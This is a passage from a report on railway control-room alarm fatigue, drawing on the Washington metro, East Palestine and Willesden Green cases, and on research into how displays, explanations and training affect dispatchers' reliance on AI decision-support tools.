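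The control centre's software looked for contradictory readings. In a typical week, it issued about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed occupied when no train was there, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed vacant when a train should have been there. Several controllers shared these alarms, which averaged nearly eight every ten minutes. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits produced most of both kinds.

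Because these alarms were so common, the metro classed them as minor. If a controller did not acknowledge one within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The software also removed a train from the screen, without any alarm, if all its track readings disappeared for 30 seconds. Faulty readings created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, and this rule was meant to clear them, but it could also remove a real train that the circuits had lost.

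In the five days before the collision, the faulty circuit detected almost no trains. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and it did not expect them to have known that a collision was coming. It inferred the desensitisation from the number of alarms and the design of the software, rather than from measurements of how controllers behaved. It was also unclear how controllers should respond to such an alarm, and the display was never meant to warn of collisions in time to prevent them. Fewer alarms would have helped only if someone had used those five days to find and repair the circuit.

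Maintenance staff had earlier signs of trouble, as the circuit had been intermittently showing trains that were not there since December 2007. A repair order opened in February 2008 and closed seven months later without any record of what had been done. The metro also had a program that could find lost trains in stored data. After the collision, engineers began checking its results twice a day, and the metro started work on a real-time alert for lost trains that would give fewer false alarms.

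### East Palestine: a warning nobody noticed

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, and the fire and hazardous cargo forced about 2,100 residents from their homes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) gives the failed bearing's readings in degrees Fahrenheit above air temperature, a scale on which a healthy bearing usually measures 20 to 25.

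| Time | Detector | Reading | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | None |
| 8.13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical, to the alert desk only |
| 8.52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Absolute, to the crew and the desk |

An absolute alert required a reading more than 200 degrees above the air temperature. Non-critical alerts covered readings between 170 and 200 degrees, a difference of 115 degrees between the two bearings on an axle, and suspicious trends. The sudden rise at Salem produced a non-critical alert. The crew received the absolute alert about a minute before the derailment.

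One analyst monitored alerts from the entire Norfolk Southern network during a 12-hour shift. The analyst did not notice the Salem alert while attending to three absolute alerts on other trains. According to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks*, the analyst worked from home without formal lunch or toilet breaks. At a hearing covered by the public radio station WYSU (2023), an investigator said the desk's supervisor had repeatedly asked for more staff.

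More staff might not have stopped the train. The procedure for this alert told the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but it set no time limit and did not require an inspection. It also did not say what the operations centre should do with the email, or who should step in if the analyst did not respond. The bearing itself was the probable cause, but the Federal Railroad Administration lists both the procedures and the staffing as possible contributing factors.

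The labels also directed attention badly because they ranked alerts only by severity. An absolute alert went by radio to the train's crew as well as to the desk, so the crews of the other three trains should already have had their warnings. Only the analyst had the warning from Salem, so the response depended entirely on the analyst, yet that warning ranked lowest.

After the derailment, the six biggest American railways agreed to stop trains when a bearing is more than 170 degrees above the air temperature. Fortune (2024) points out that the new limit would probably have changed nothing, because the Salem reading was far below 170 and the next one was already above the old limit. Heat can take a while to reach the part of the bearing that detectors measure.

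A rule based on the rise between detectors would have had a better chance. Keppen, a retired locomotive engineer and union officer, asked whether a rise of 65 degrees from one detector to the next should be enough to stop a train. The answer depends on how many healthy bearings show the same rise, which cannot be determined from one failed bearing's readings. Norfolk Southern's trend analysis stopped trains 876 times in 2022 and led to the removal of 158 cars, a rate of 18%, slightly higher than the 14% for the detectors' own alarms.

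The industry has since tried to catch more failures without a matching rise in false alarms. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* describes a rule, in force since July 2025, that lowers from 200 to 170 degrees the bearing temperature at which a railway must remove a car from service. The rule applies only if the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others, because sunshine can heat healthy bearings too. This comparison works like the second check in the camera example. The six railways also run a common algorithm for spotting trends alongside their own, and share its alerts.

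PBS reported that Norfolk Southern put two people on the desk and aimed for three. In *Driving safety and innovation*, the company reports that trackside detectors triggered 31.1% fewer train stops in 2025, with 4.2% more axles inspected, which is about a third fewer stops per axle. Either better or less sensitive detectors could produce this result, so the figure has to be read with a count of missed failures.

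### How British drivers cancel true warnings

People can stop paying attention to true alerts, as well as false ones, if the alerts rarely give them new information. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches a signal that shows caution or stop. The driver has to press a button within a few seconds, or the brakes come on. The horn is the same for a red signal as for the cautionary yellow ones, which are much more common, and the driver has usually seen the signal already. Pressing the button can become a habit, even though nearly every warning is true.

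In October 1999, a driver at Ladbroke Grove in London cancelled the warning for a red signal and carried on into the path of another train, and 31 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the signal's poor visibility and low sunlight most likely led the driver to believe it was clear. The collision therefore cannot be attributed to habit, but it does show that pressing a button to cancel a warning does not prove that a person has understood it.

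Telling drivers to think before cancelling would not have fixed this weakness in the equipment. Britain later installed the Train Protection and Warning System, which applies the brakes at many red signals whether or not the driver has cancelled the earlier warning. Where a missed warning can kill, a railway should look for a safeguard like this before adding another audible warning. A control room has the same problem if staff must click on dozens of routine messages to clear the screen.

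### Camera alerts at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested AI camera alerts at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations* describes software that analysed pictures from existing cameras, some 20 years old, and sent alerts to supervisors on a computer and a tablet. Supervisors could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. Use of the system was voluntary.

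The table gives some of the counts. They include simulations, in which staff acted out events to train and test the software, so they are not counts of real incidents.

| Alert | Number | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Not sent to station staff, because of concerns about violence |
| Entering closed areas | Over 7,000 | TfL removed one platform gate from the alerts |
| Standing over the yellow line for over 30 seconds | 2,194 | Staff made many more announcements |
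| Sitting on a bench for over 10 minutes | 1,953 | Intended to help staff notice people at risk |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Switched off because of false alarms |
| Stranded passengers | 127 | At the gates or stairs |
| Unattended items | 76 | Some led staff to investigate |
| Raised arms | 66 | A substitute for detecting aggression |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | The station has no lift |
| Weapons | 6 | No real incidents reported |

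Some alerts were wrong. The software could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and direct sunlight and shadows also caused errors. At the ticket gates, it reported children who followed their parents through as fare evaders. TfL fixed this by making the software ignore anyone shorter than the gate, so it presumably also misses some real fare evasion by children.

Other alerts were correct but useless. The litter detector accurately found newspapers and paper cups, but its alerts frustrated staff so much that TfL turned it off. Counting only false alarms would have missed this problem. The platform gate alert correctly reported a train operator each time a train terminated there and had to be emptied. Night staff already knew who was in the closed station, so they asked TfL to switch off all alerts except those about people on the track.

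The system produced more than 44,000 alerts. It acknowledged 25,000 automatically and sent over 19,000 to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Staff acknowledged more than 60% of the alerts sent to them, but the number they acknowledged fell in the later months. TfL links the falling use partly to supervisors who worked at the station only occasionally and forgot their login details or how to use the system, and to a small group who did not want to use it.

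Staff did not clearly respond more often to more serious alerts. They acknowledged 63% of the alerts about crime and antisocial behaviour, nearly all of which concerned bikes and scooters, but only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which included people leaning over the platform edge. However, a missing acknowledgement does not prove that nobody acted, because a supervisor may have made an announcement without touching the tablet.

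Response times are just as hard to interpret. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days later, which raised the average. TfL then had the software acknowledge any alert still unanswered after an hour. That tidied the list but removed the evidence that an alert had gone unanswered, much as the 60-second rule did in Washington. Recording such alerts as expired would have been better.

Staff in the trial found some alerts useful. TfL reports that the software detected several people who had fallen and needed help. But TfL had no comparable station without the software, so it cannot tell whether the alerts prevented injuries.

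### What a count of valid alarms leaves out

安 reports nearly 310,000 valid alarms from China's trackside cameras, but without the number of false alarms, nobody can tell how dependable the cameras are. If there were also 310,000 false alarms, about half of all alarms were valid, but if there were 31 million, only about 1% were, and staff would have spent most of their time looking at empty track.

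The count also has no start date and does not separate people on the rails from harmless objects. It averages between five and six valid alarms per camera. A railway considering a similar system should ask how many false alarms each camera raises per day, and what share of staged intrusions the system caught in darkness, rain and snow.

### Grouping, ranking, routing and retiring alerts

How many alerts a person can handle depends on how much work each one creates. EEMUA 191, a guide for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, treats an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes as manageable over long periods. It isn't a railway standard, and an average can hide busy periods. Norfolk Southern's alarms and trend alerts together stopped about four trains a day in 2022, but on the night of the derailment the analyst had three absolute alerts at once. A railway should therefore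 replay its busiest hours to check whether staff can handle every alert.

Grouping alerts by cause can remove many of them at once. In Washington, a single entry for each faulty circuit would have replaced a stream of alarms with a list of about 100 circuits for maintenance staff to start with. But grouping should not hide a fault getting worse. The Fort Totten circuit first reported trains that weren't there and later failed to detect real trains, which is much more dangerous. A change like that should create a new alert, even if someone has already acknowledged the old fault.

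The ranking of alerts should account for how likely the event is, how much harm it could do and how soon someone has to act. A 2% chance of an accident as harmful as 3,000 minutes of delay has an expected harm equal to 60 minutes of delay, while a 50% chance of a ten-minute delay has an expected harm of five minutes. The possible accident should come first unless the delay needs an immediate decision. An alert should also move up the list if nobody else has received it. Wording and layout can then help staff see the order at a glance.

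**Routing** means sending each alert to someone who can act on it. Litter alerts could go to cleaners and bearing trends to maintenance staff. A later London trial at Custom House station sends alerts about objects on the track to control centre staff, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*. Each serious alert also needs a deadline and a second recipient. For example, if the analyst has not opened a bearing alert within five minutes, it could go to a dispatcher with authority to stop the train. The second recipient must know how to respond.

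Retiring an alert is reasonable when it rarely leads to action and missing an event would do little harm. Staff should be able to propose this, but one person should be responsible for the decision and record the reason. Narrowing the conditions that trigger an alert is often safer than switching it off. At Willesden Green, TfL could perhaps have silenced the platform gate alert only while staff were emptying a train, so that it still warned of trespassers at other times.

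A retired detector can also keep running without notifying anyone. The railway can then compare a sample of its silent detections with camera recordings and incident reports. If the detector caught serious events that staff missed, the railway can bring the alert back with a higher threshold or send it to someone else.

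## Designing the display and the explanations

The display has to help staff judge an alert or recommendation in the time they have. A dispatcher should be able to see at a glance what the tool is doing, why, what it will do next, how certain its advice is and which factors it leaves out. But reading all of this takes attention away from the traffic, and a plausible reason can make bad advice more convincing.

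### One conflict displayed three ways

Suppose an express and a regional train are approaching a single-track section from opposite ends and will both reach it at 14.20. The express takes four minutes to cross it and the regional train takes eight. The tool recommends sending the express first, because the regional train would then wait four minutes, whereas the express would wait eight if the regional train went first.

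The trains could also pass in a loop halfway along the section. The express would reach the loop at 14.22 and wait two minutes for the regional train, which would lose no time. The tool has ruled this out because its data, last updated at 11.40, lists the loop as closed. Maintenance staff reopened it at 13.00.

| Display | What the dispatcher sees |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Send the express first. Decide by 14.15. |
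| Recommendation with reasons | Send the express first. Decide by 14.15. Adds 4 minutes of delay, against 8 if the regional train goes first. Reverse the order if the express is due after 14.22. |
| Options with consequences | The three options in the next table, and the same deadline |

| Option | Express | Regional train | Total delay | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express first | 0 min | 4 min | 4 min | Better than regional first if the express is due before 14.22 |
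| Regional train first | 8 min | 0 min | 8 min | Better than express first if the express is due after 14.22 |
| Pass in the loop | 2 min | 0 min | 2 min | Unavailable: loop listed as closed at 11.40 |

With the bare recommendation, the dispatcher can only accept it, reject it or work out the whole conflict by hand. The second display adds a condition to watch. If the express loses another *x* minutes, sending it first makes the regional train wait 4 + *x* minutes, and sending the regional train first makes the express wait 8 − *x* minutes. The two delays are equal when *x* is 2, so the advice to send the express first is wrong if the express arrives after 14.22.

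A confidence score would be less useful here, because a dispatcher who reads "85% sure" still doesn't know that the recommendation depends on when the express arrives. The score is also misleading unless about 85 of every 100 recommendations marked that way turn out to be right.

The first two displays do not show the mistake about the loop, because they leave out plans that the tool excluded. The list of options includes the loop, so a dispatcher who knows that it has reopened can correct the data and save two minutes. Adding the line "Loop not considered: listed as closed at 11.40" to the second display would also show the mistake, and would give the dispatcher less to read than the list.

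The dispatcher also needs to know how long is left to decide. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time needed to carry it out. In this example, the route has to be ready by 14.18 and takes three minutes to agree and set, so the dispatcher has to decide by 14.15. A countdown to 14.20, when the trains reach the single track, would overstate the time left to decide by five minutes. The display should also show whether the tool is still calculating, waiting for approval or already sending the decision to the signaller, and what will happen if nobody responds.

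### Three levels of transparency for metro drivers

In 2024, researchers at Southwest Jiaotong University in China reported a simulator experiment on *transparency*, meaning how much a display shows about what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The 32 participants had professional training in train driving but were only 20 to 23. Each made three trips of about 30 minutes on a simulated metro line at GoA2, with a different display for each trip and the displays in random order.

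The simplest display showed what the train was doing or what the driver had to do. The second added a reason, for example that the train ahead was closer than the safe braking distance. The third also predicted what would happen next and how long it would take.

On each trip, the train got too close to the one ahead, and the display showed instructions to brake and then to make an emergency stop. An object also appeared on the track without warning from the system. Twice per trip, the researchers covered the screen and asked the driver about the situation.

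| Average result | What | What and why | What, why and what next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to brake when told | 1.66 s | 1.68 s | 1.10 s |
| Time to make an emergency stop when told | 1.51 s | 1.43 s | 0.77 s |
| Time to brake for the unannounced object | 1.41 s | 1.39 s | 1.52 s |
| Workload score | 3.46 | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| Confidence in the system, out of 7 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 3.97 |
| Acceptance of the display, out of 7 | 4.05 | 4.46 | 4.22 |
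| Total time looking at the display | 95 s | 105 s | 179 s |

Drivers responded to the emergency command 0.74 seconds faster with the third display than with the simplest one. A train at 80 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. Some of this gain probably came from advance notice, because the third display warned drivers before the command and the researchers started timing at the command. A plain "prepare to brake" message might have worked just as well.

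The third display brought no benefit for the unannounced object. The small differences in reaction time were not statistically significant, but drivers looked at this display for nearly twice as long as at the simplest one. With the third display, they were better at predicting what would happen than with the second, but worse at noticing what was happening now than with either of the others. Overall awareness did not differ significantly between the displays. Interviews suggested that drivers had started to wait for the next message instead of looking for information in the tunnel. More information can therefore help drivers with faults that the system detects, but make them less attentive to faults that it misses.

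Drivers liked the middle display best, although it did not make them significantly faster or more aware than the simplest one. A railway that chose a display by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick one that made them feel better informed without improving their performance. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), which tested 64 participants in a driving simulator of automated cars, also found that an explanatory display did not help them take over significantly faster.

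The metro experiment did not test whether drivers' trust was calibrated. The displays sometimes failed to give a warning, but they never gave a wrong reason, so drivers never had to reject one. The survey of Chinese subway dispatchers has a similar gap, because it linked a clear interface to trust but not to better decisions. *Impact of Initial Levels of Trust in Automation* (Ding, Zhi and colleagues, 2025), from the same university team, examines metro drivers' initial trust. This trust could affect how they read a display, since a driver who already trusts the train may see less reason to check its explanations.

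Six railway experts had two criticisms of the third display. Drivers had to switch between speeds, distances and times and do mental arithmetic, and the display gave them predictions about things they could already see, such as the distance to a station. The researchers suggest showing how far the train has deviated from its plan and leaving out messages that do not help with the current task.

### When reasons make wrong advice more convincing

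Explanations may make people agree with an AI more often instead of helping them find its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI than without it, but explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

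On a railway, this trade-off might still be worthwhile. Suppose giving reasons leads dispatchers to accept nine more good recommendations in every hundred, but also three more bad ones. The reasons reduce total delay as long as a bad recommendation adds less than three times the delay that a good one saves. Giving reasons would be much harder to justify if a bad recommendation could stop a whole line.

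Other experiments have found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. If checking took nearly as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check.

Much of the disagreement between the studies may come from how easily people could check the explanations. An explanation of why a review seems positive can sound sensible even when the conclusion is wrong, whereas people can see whether a marked path through a maze hits a wall. A dispatcher can check "Loop listed as closed at 11.40" with one phone call, but has no quick way to find out whether the similarity in "Similar to 340 past conflicts" matters.

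A railway can judge a proposed explanation by asking how a dispatcher would discover that it was wrong, and how long that would take. Many technical explanations do badly on this test. A chart of how much each input contributed to a recommendation may show that an express train's delay had the most influence, but not whether the forecast of that delay is right. The German dispatchers who told Kopp and colleagues that they had no time for detailed explanations may have been right to place little value on them.

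### Asking for the dispatcher's judgement first

People may examine advice more critically if they have already thought about the problem. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to encourage this. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

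Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Staff may therefore complain about a useful safeguard, so complaints alone are a poor reason to remove one.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied a similar design with 19 veterinary radiologists, who are closer to dispatchers because they were doing their own professional work. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's opinion agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Both recording a finding first and showing explanations can therefore change how often people follow advice without making them better at telling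 good advice from bad.

The radiologists did not take longer overall when they had to answer first, probably because they had to examine the X-ray either way. Dispatchers are likely to lose more time. Suppose a dispatcher needs one minute to check a recommendation and two and a half to work out a plan from scratch. If comparing the two plans also takes one minute, planning first adds two and a half minutes per conflict, or 25 minutes an hour with ten conflicts. A quick choice between "express first" and "regional first" would take much less time but also involve less thought.

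Mussi and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the dispatcher proposes a plan and the AI checks it or explores alternatives. This avoids some of that extra work, because the dispatcher's effort goes into the plan itself rather than into an answer that the tool may immediately replace. The tool could show nothing if the plan is nearly as good as its own, and otherwise show the specific problem, such as an eight-minute wait for the express.

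Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice does not necessarily help them learn. In Gajos and Mamykina's 2022 experiments, people who made a choice and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but did not learn. Those who received only an explanation, and had to reach their own conclusion, made better decisions and also learned. *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, a poster by Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler from the AI4REALNET project, builds on this research and argues that staff must engage with what an AI shows them to learn from it.

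### Evidence for and against each option

Another way to make people think is to leave out the recommendation and show evidence for and against each option. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name *evaluative AI*, and Le and colleagues tested a version in 2024. Participants shown the evidence made more accurate decisions than those given recommendations. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also made slightly too little use of it when it was right.

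Electricity companies have applied the idea in a control room with GridOptions, a tool that helps staff prevent overloaded power lines by changing how parts of the grid are connected. According to *GridOptions Tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions*, it produces several strategies with different trade-offs between grid security and the complexity of the changes. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, state that showing evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. They base this on the concept of evaluative AI rather than results from grid operators.

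GridOptions is for planning the next day, so its users have far more time than a dispatcher facing a conflict in ten minutes. The number of delays to compare also grows with the number of trains. Three plans for two trains contain six delays, but three plans for ten trains contain 30. A rail display would have to show each plan's total delay and the few trains for which the plans differ most. It should also leave out any option that is worse than another in every respect, or the dispatcher will waste time rejecting it.

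These experiments outside rail may underestimate what experienced staff could do with a good display. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such results may partly reflect how researchers study the problem, because people need experience and feedback on outcomes to make good decisions. A dispatching display could provide some of this feedback by showing afterwards that the express actually arrived at 14.25 and that the regional train should have gone first. A railway would have to test whether this improves the dispatcher's later decisions.

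### What railway projects have actually tested

The French railway SNCF, the grid operator RTE, the aircraft manufacturer Dassault Aviation and the telecoms company Orange worked with the research institute IRT SystemX on an AI assistant for control rooms and cockpits. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of workshops in which operators and experts from each industry discussed their work, corrected scenarios of how the assistant might help, and tried increasingly detailed mock-ups. SNCF's scenario was a disruption caused by a passenger who felt unwell.

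In the resulting design, the assistant offers recommendations only when the operator asks. The operator can compare them, apply one or propose another solution. Having to ask gives operators a chance to think before they see any advice, much like the click-to-see design in the food experiment. But an operator who hasn't noticed a problem, or is too busy to ask, gets no recommendation.

Workshop participants considered many of the functions relevant to their work. The workshops did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and the final prototype had not yet been evaluated when Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues wrote the paper in 2024. *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant*, which concerns a first version for railways, describes its results as preliminary and its experiments as limited in scale. These results are not enough to establish how the assistant affects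 dispatching.

The technology has since become an open-source platform called InteractiveAI. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) lists transfers to RTE, Orange and two organisations outside the original project. SNCF is not among them, so the transfers are not evidence that French dispatchers use the assistant in daily work.

AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, also builds on InteractiveAI. Its partners include the Swiss and German railways. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose that the project's tools should provide explanations, let staff explore alternatives, prompt them to reflect and show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, a display might show a dispatcher that they nearly always send expresses first. That could help the dispatcher notice a bias, but could also feel like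 surveillance if managers see the same display.

According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project had built AI agents for simulated railways and "what-if" displays by September 2025. It had also written a test protocol with 62 measures and 12 scenarios, covering workload, trust and usability as well as technical performance. The report gives no results from dispatchers. Only one publication listed by CORDIS mentions a user evaluation in its title. That study, Viebahn et al. (2025), concerns power grids and assesses the user experience of GridOptions.

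*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer method in five simulated scenarios. Trains reserve track a short time ahead, and fixed rules settle conflicts between them and prevent any train from waiting forever. Dispatchers could see the reasons for each local decision and adjust the rules within limits. The method got every train through in all five scenarios, while the baseline always ended in deadlock. But Ließner and colleagues chose that baseline as a stress test, not to represent an experienced dispatcher. The simulation also had no real signalling or timetable constraints. No dispatchers took part, so "human-centric" describes the design's aim.

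The US Federal Railroad Administration's *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* presents the Automation Awareness Assistant, a display concept intended to help drivers understand what automated functions are doing. The project's first phase produced the concept but did not test its effect on drivers.

Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, found the same shortage of tests in a wider search. They analysed 25 studies from 2015 to 2025 that dealt in some depth with explainability, trust or situational awareness. Only seven covered explainability, and only 11 took a user-centred approach to testing. Two concerned railways. One dealt with trust and involved users in the design. The other, by Sobrie and Verschelde, combined personalised explanations with comparisons between colleagues, and used interviews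 to learn what people thought of them.

The search used terms such as "control room", "decision support system" and "artificial intelligence", so it may have missed relevant research. It could easily have missed a study of "traffic management" with an "optimiser", for example. Even so, a railway buying an explainable dispatching tool today can't point to a solid body of tests in which explanations led dispatchers to reject more bad advice.

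### Displays for seconds and displays for minutes

Until such tests exist, a railway can reasonably start by choosing a display based on how much time staff have. The divisions below are a judgement based mostly on research outside rail, so a railway should adjust them after timing its own staff.

| Time for each decision | Suitable display | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | One instruction, with a short reason if there is room | "Brake: train ahead too close" |
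| One or two minutes | One recommendation, its main effect, the condition that would reverse it and any important data it lacks | "Express first, unless due after 14.22. Loop not considered: listed as closed at 11.40." |
| Several minutes | Two or three options with their consequences | Delays to each train for three ways to use a single track |
| Half an hour or more | The dispatcher's own plan, followed by the tool's check, or evidence for and against each option | Planning traffic around tomorrow's track closure |

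These times are per decision, and a dispatcher with four conflicts to settle in five minutes has only 75 seconds for each. The display could switch to single recommendations when several conflicts are waiting, as long as it keeps the same layout and still shows which data is missing. If it switched back and forth every minute, though, staff would have to find their place again each time.

The display can hide details behind a click if the dispatcher needs them only occasionally. The age of the closure data should stay visible, since a dispatcher who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to open another window. Options should disappear once the signaller no longer has time to carry them out, and a short note should explain why. Otherwise, a dispatcher who finishes comparing the three plans at 14.16 may choose one that was possible only until 14.15.

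## Training staff to use the tool and to work without it

A display can show that closure data is hours old, but the dispatcher still has to realise that the advice may be wrong, find a better plan and carry it out in time. Learning to operate the tool does not prepare anyone for this. Training has four aims, and each needs its own exercise and pass mark because a person can do well at one and badly at another. The figures below are illustrative.

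| Aim | Exercise | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the tool uses and cannot see | Say whether the tool has taken account of 12 facts, such as a closure reported by phone | At least 11 correct |
| Judge individual recommendations | Accept or reject 40 recorded recommendations, 30 good and 10 bad, in the time available at work | Accept at least 27 good ones and reject at least 8 bad ones |
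| Notice failure and take over | Handle traffic in a simulator while the data freezes, a warning fails to appear and a wrong recommendation arrives, all unannounced | Notice every failure and have a workable plan before it is too late to act |
| Keep the unaided skill | Handle two hours of simulated traffic without the tool, including a disruption | No more than 10% more delay than in the same person's test before the tool arrived |

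Richta recommends teaching users how developers check a tool's quality, how to interpret its accuracy figures and what biases it may have. People who enter data by hand also need to know how their mistakes affect the tool's results. In *ADA-PMB*, Richta describes the German dispatching assistant as support for routine dispatching, so its users have to recognise when a disruption is no longer routine. Researchers disagree about whether knowing a system increases trust in it, but this training is meant to help staff predict the tool's errors.

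### Scoring both kinds of error

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of *appropriate reliance* as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A single overall score does not measure this, because a trainee who accepts all 40 recommendations in the second exercise gets 75% without judging any of them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was also right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was correct in about two-thirds of those. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, so they still followed most of the incorrect advice. Telling such people to be more sceptical could easily make them reject more of both.

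Ten bad recommendations are enough for practice but too few for a reliable test. Someone who recognises 70% of bad advice on average has a 38% chance of spotting at least eight out of ten. With 20 bad recommendations and a pass mark of 16, the chance falls to 24%. Bad advice is also far more common in this exercise than it should be at work, so instructors should tell trainees the tool's real error rate afterwards. Otherwise, trainees may keep looking for mistakes in good recommendations.

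### Letting trainees see the tool fail

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an aid's advice more after experiencing its failures. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Verifying a diagnosis required looking up certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it each person looked up.

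Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but still not always enough. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it, and they had generally checked less than the others (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). A 2006 paper by the same three researchers also found that experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make people check more while the aid was silent.

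Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. Twenty-three engineering students first learned to find faults by hand in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training.

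| Later failure | Warned only | Warned and had experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault: did not notice in time | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault: did not notice in time | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: followed it | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The training helped only with the kind of failure it had included. Students who had only been warned about failures caught up after one real miss, so the main benefit was that the others had already made that mistake in training. This could be valuable on a railway, where the first missed warning may concern a person on the track. But staff who have practised only with missing warnings may remain just as likely to follow a wrong train order recommended by the tool.

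Another experiment tested 45 participants a week after training. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were again very likely to follow it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the three-hour test.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation*, all of whom first had to pass a test of their manual skills. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

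| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the wrong advice, no earlier failure | Followed the wrong advice, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but almost all of it came from the shorter session. These numbers are too small to establish that the benefit fades as the aid keeps working well. They are still a good reason to repeat the exercise instead of relying on one bad experience during the first course.

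Some people checked all the relevant information and still followed wrong advice. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked up all the information that contradicted it, but most of them seemed not to have taken it in. Manzey and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which 11 of the 18 people who followed wrong advice had looked up all the necessary information. People who recognised the error spent longer on the contradictory readings.

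A railway should test whether trainees understand what they are checking, as well as whether they open the right window. For example, before opening the closure list, a trainee could say which entry would make the recommendation wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical article, recommends similar checks for contradictions, as well as simulations with deliberate AI errors. This recommendation is not evidence that the exercises work.

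Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In the experiments, some people still followed wrong advice whichever training they received, which fits that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. But the results also suggest that a well-chosen exercise can make the error less common. All the participants worked in simulations, and nobody has established how long the benefit would last among dispatchers.

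### Why a warning to stay vigilant is weak

Most people in the spacecraft experiment who had received only a warning missed the first silent failure, even though a fault occurred about every seven minutes. A good railway tool fails far less often. If it fails silently once in 3,200 hours at a desk, a dispatcher who works 1,600 hours a year will encounter a silent failure about once every two years.

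A dispatcher told to "stay vigilant" during those two years has nothing to detect and can't know whether they are watching well enough, because checking the screen carefully and barely looking at it lead to the same result on nearly every shift. They also haven't been told where to look or what to stop doing to make time for checking.

Specific checks are easier to teach and carry out than a general instruction to stay alert. Every half-hour, staff could compare the number of trains in the tool with the number in the main control system. They could also call to confirm any closure more than an hour old before accepting advice that depends on it. These checks give staff a result even when nothing is wrong. Airport security inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images so that screeners have something to find. A railway could do the same with recorded camera images, provided the test never delays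 the response to a real person on the track.

### What 20 hours of AI training did not prevent

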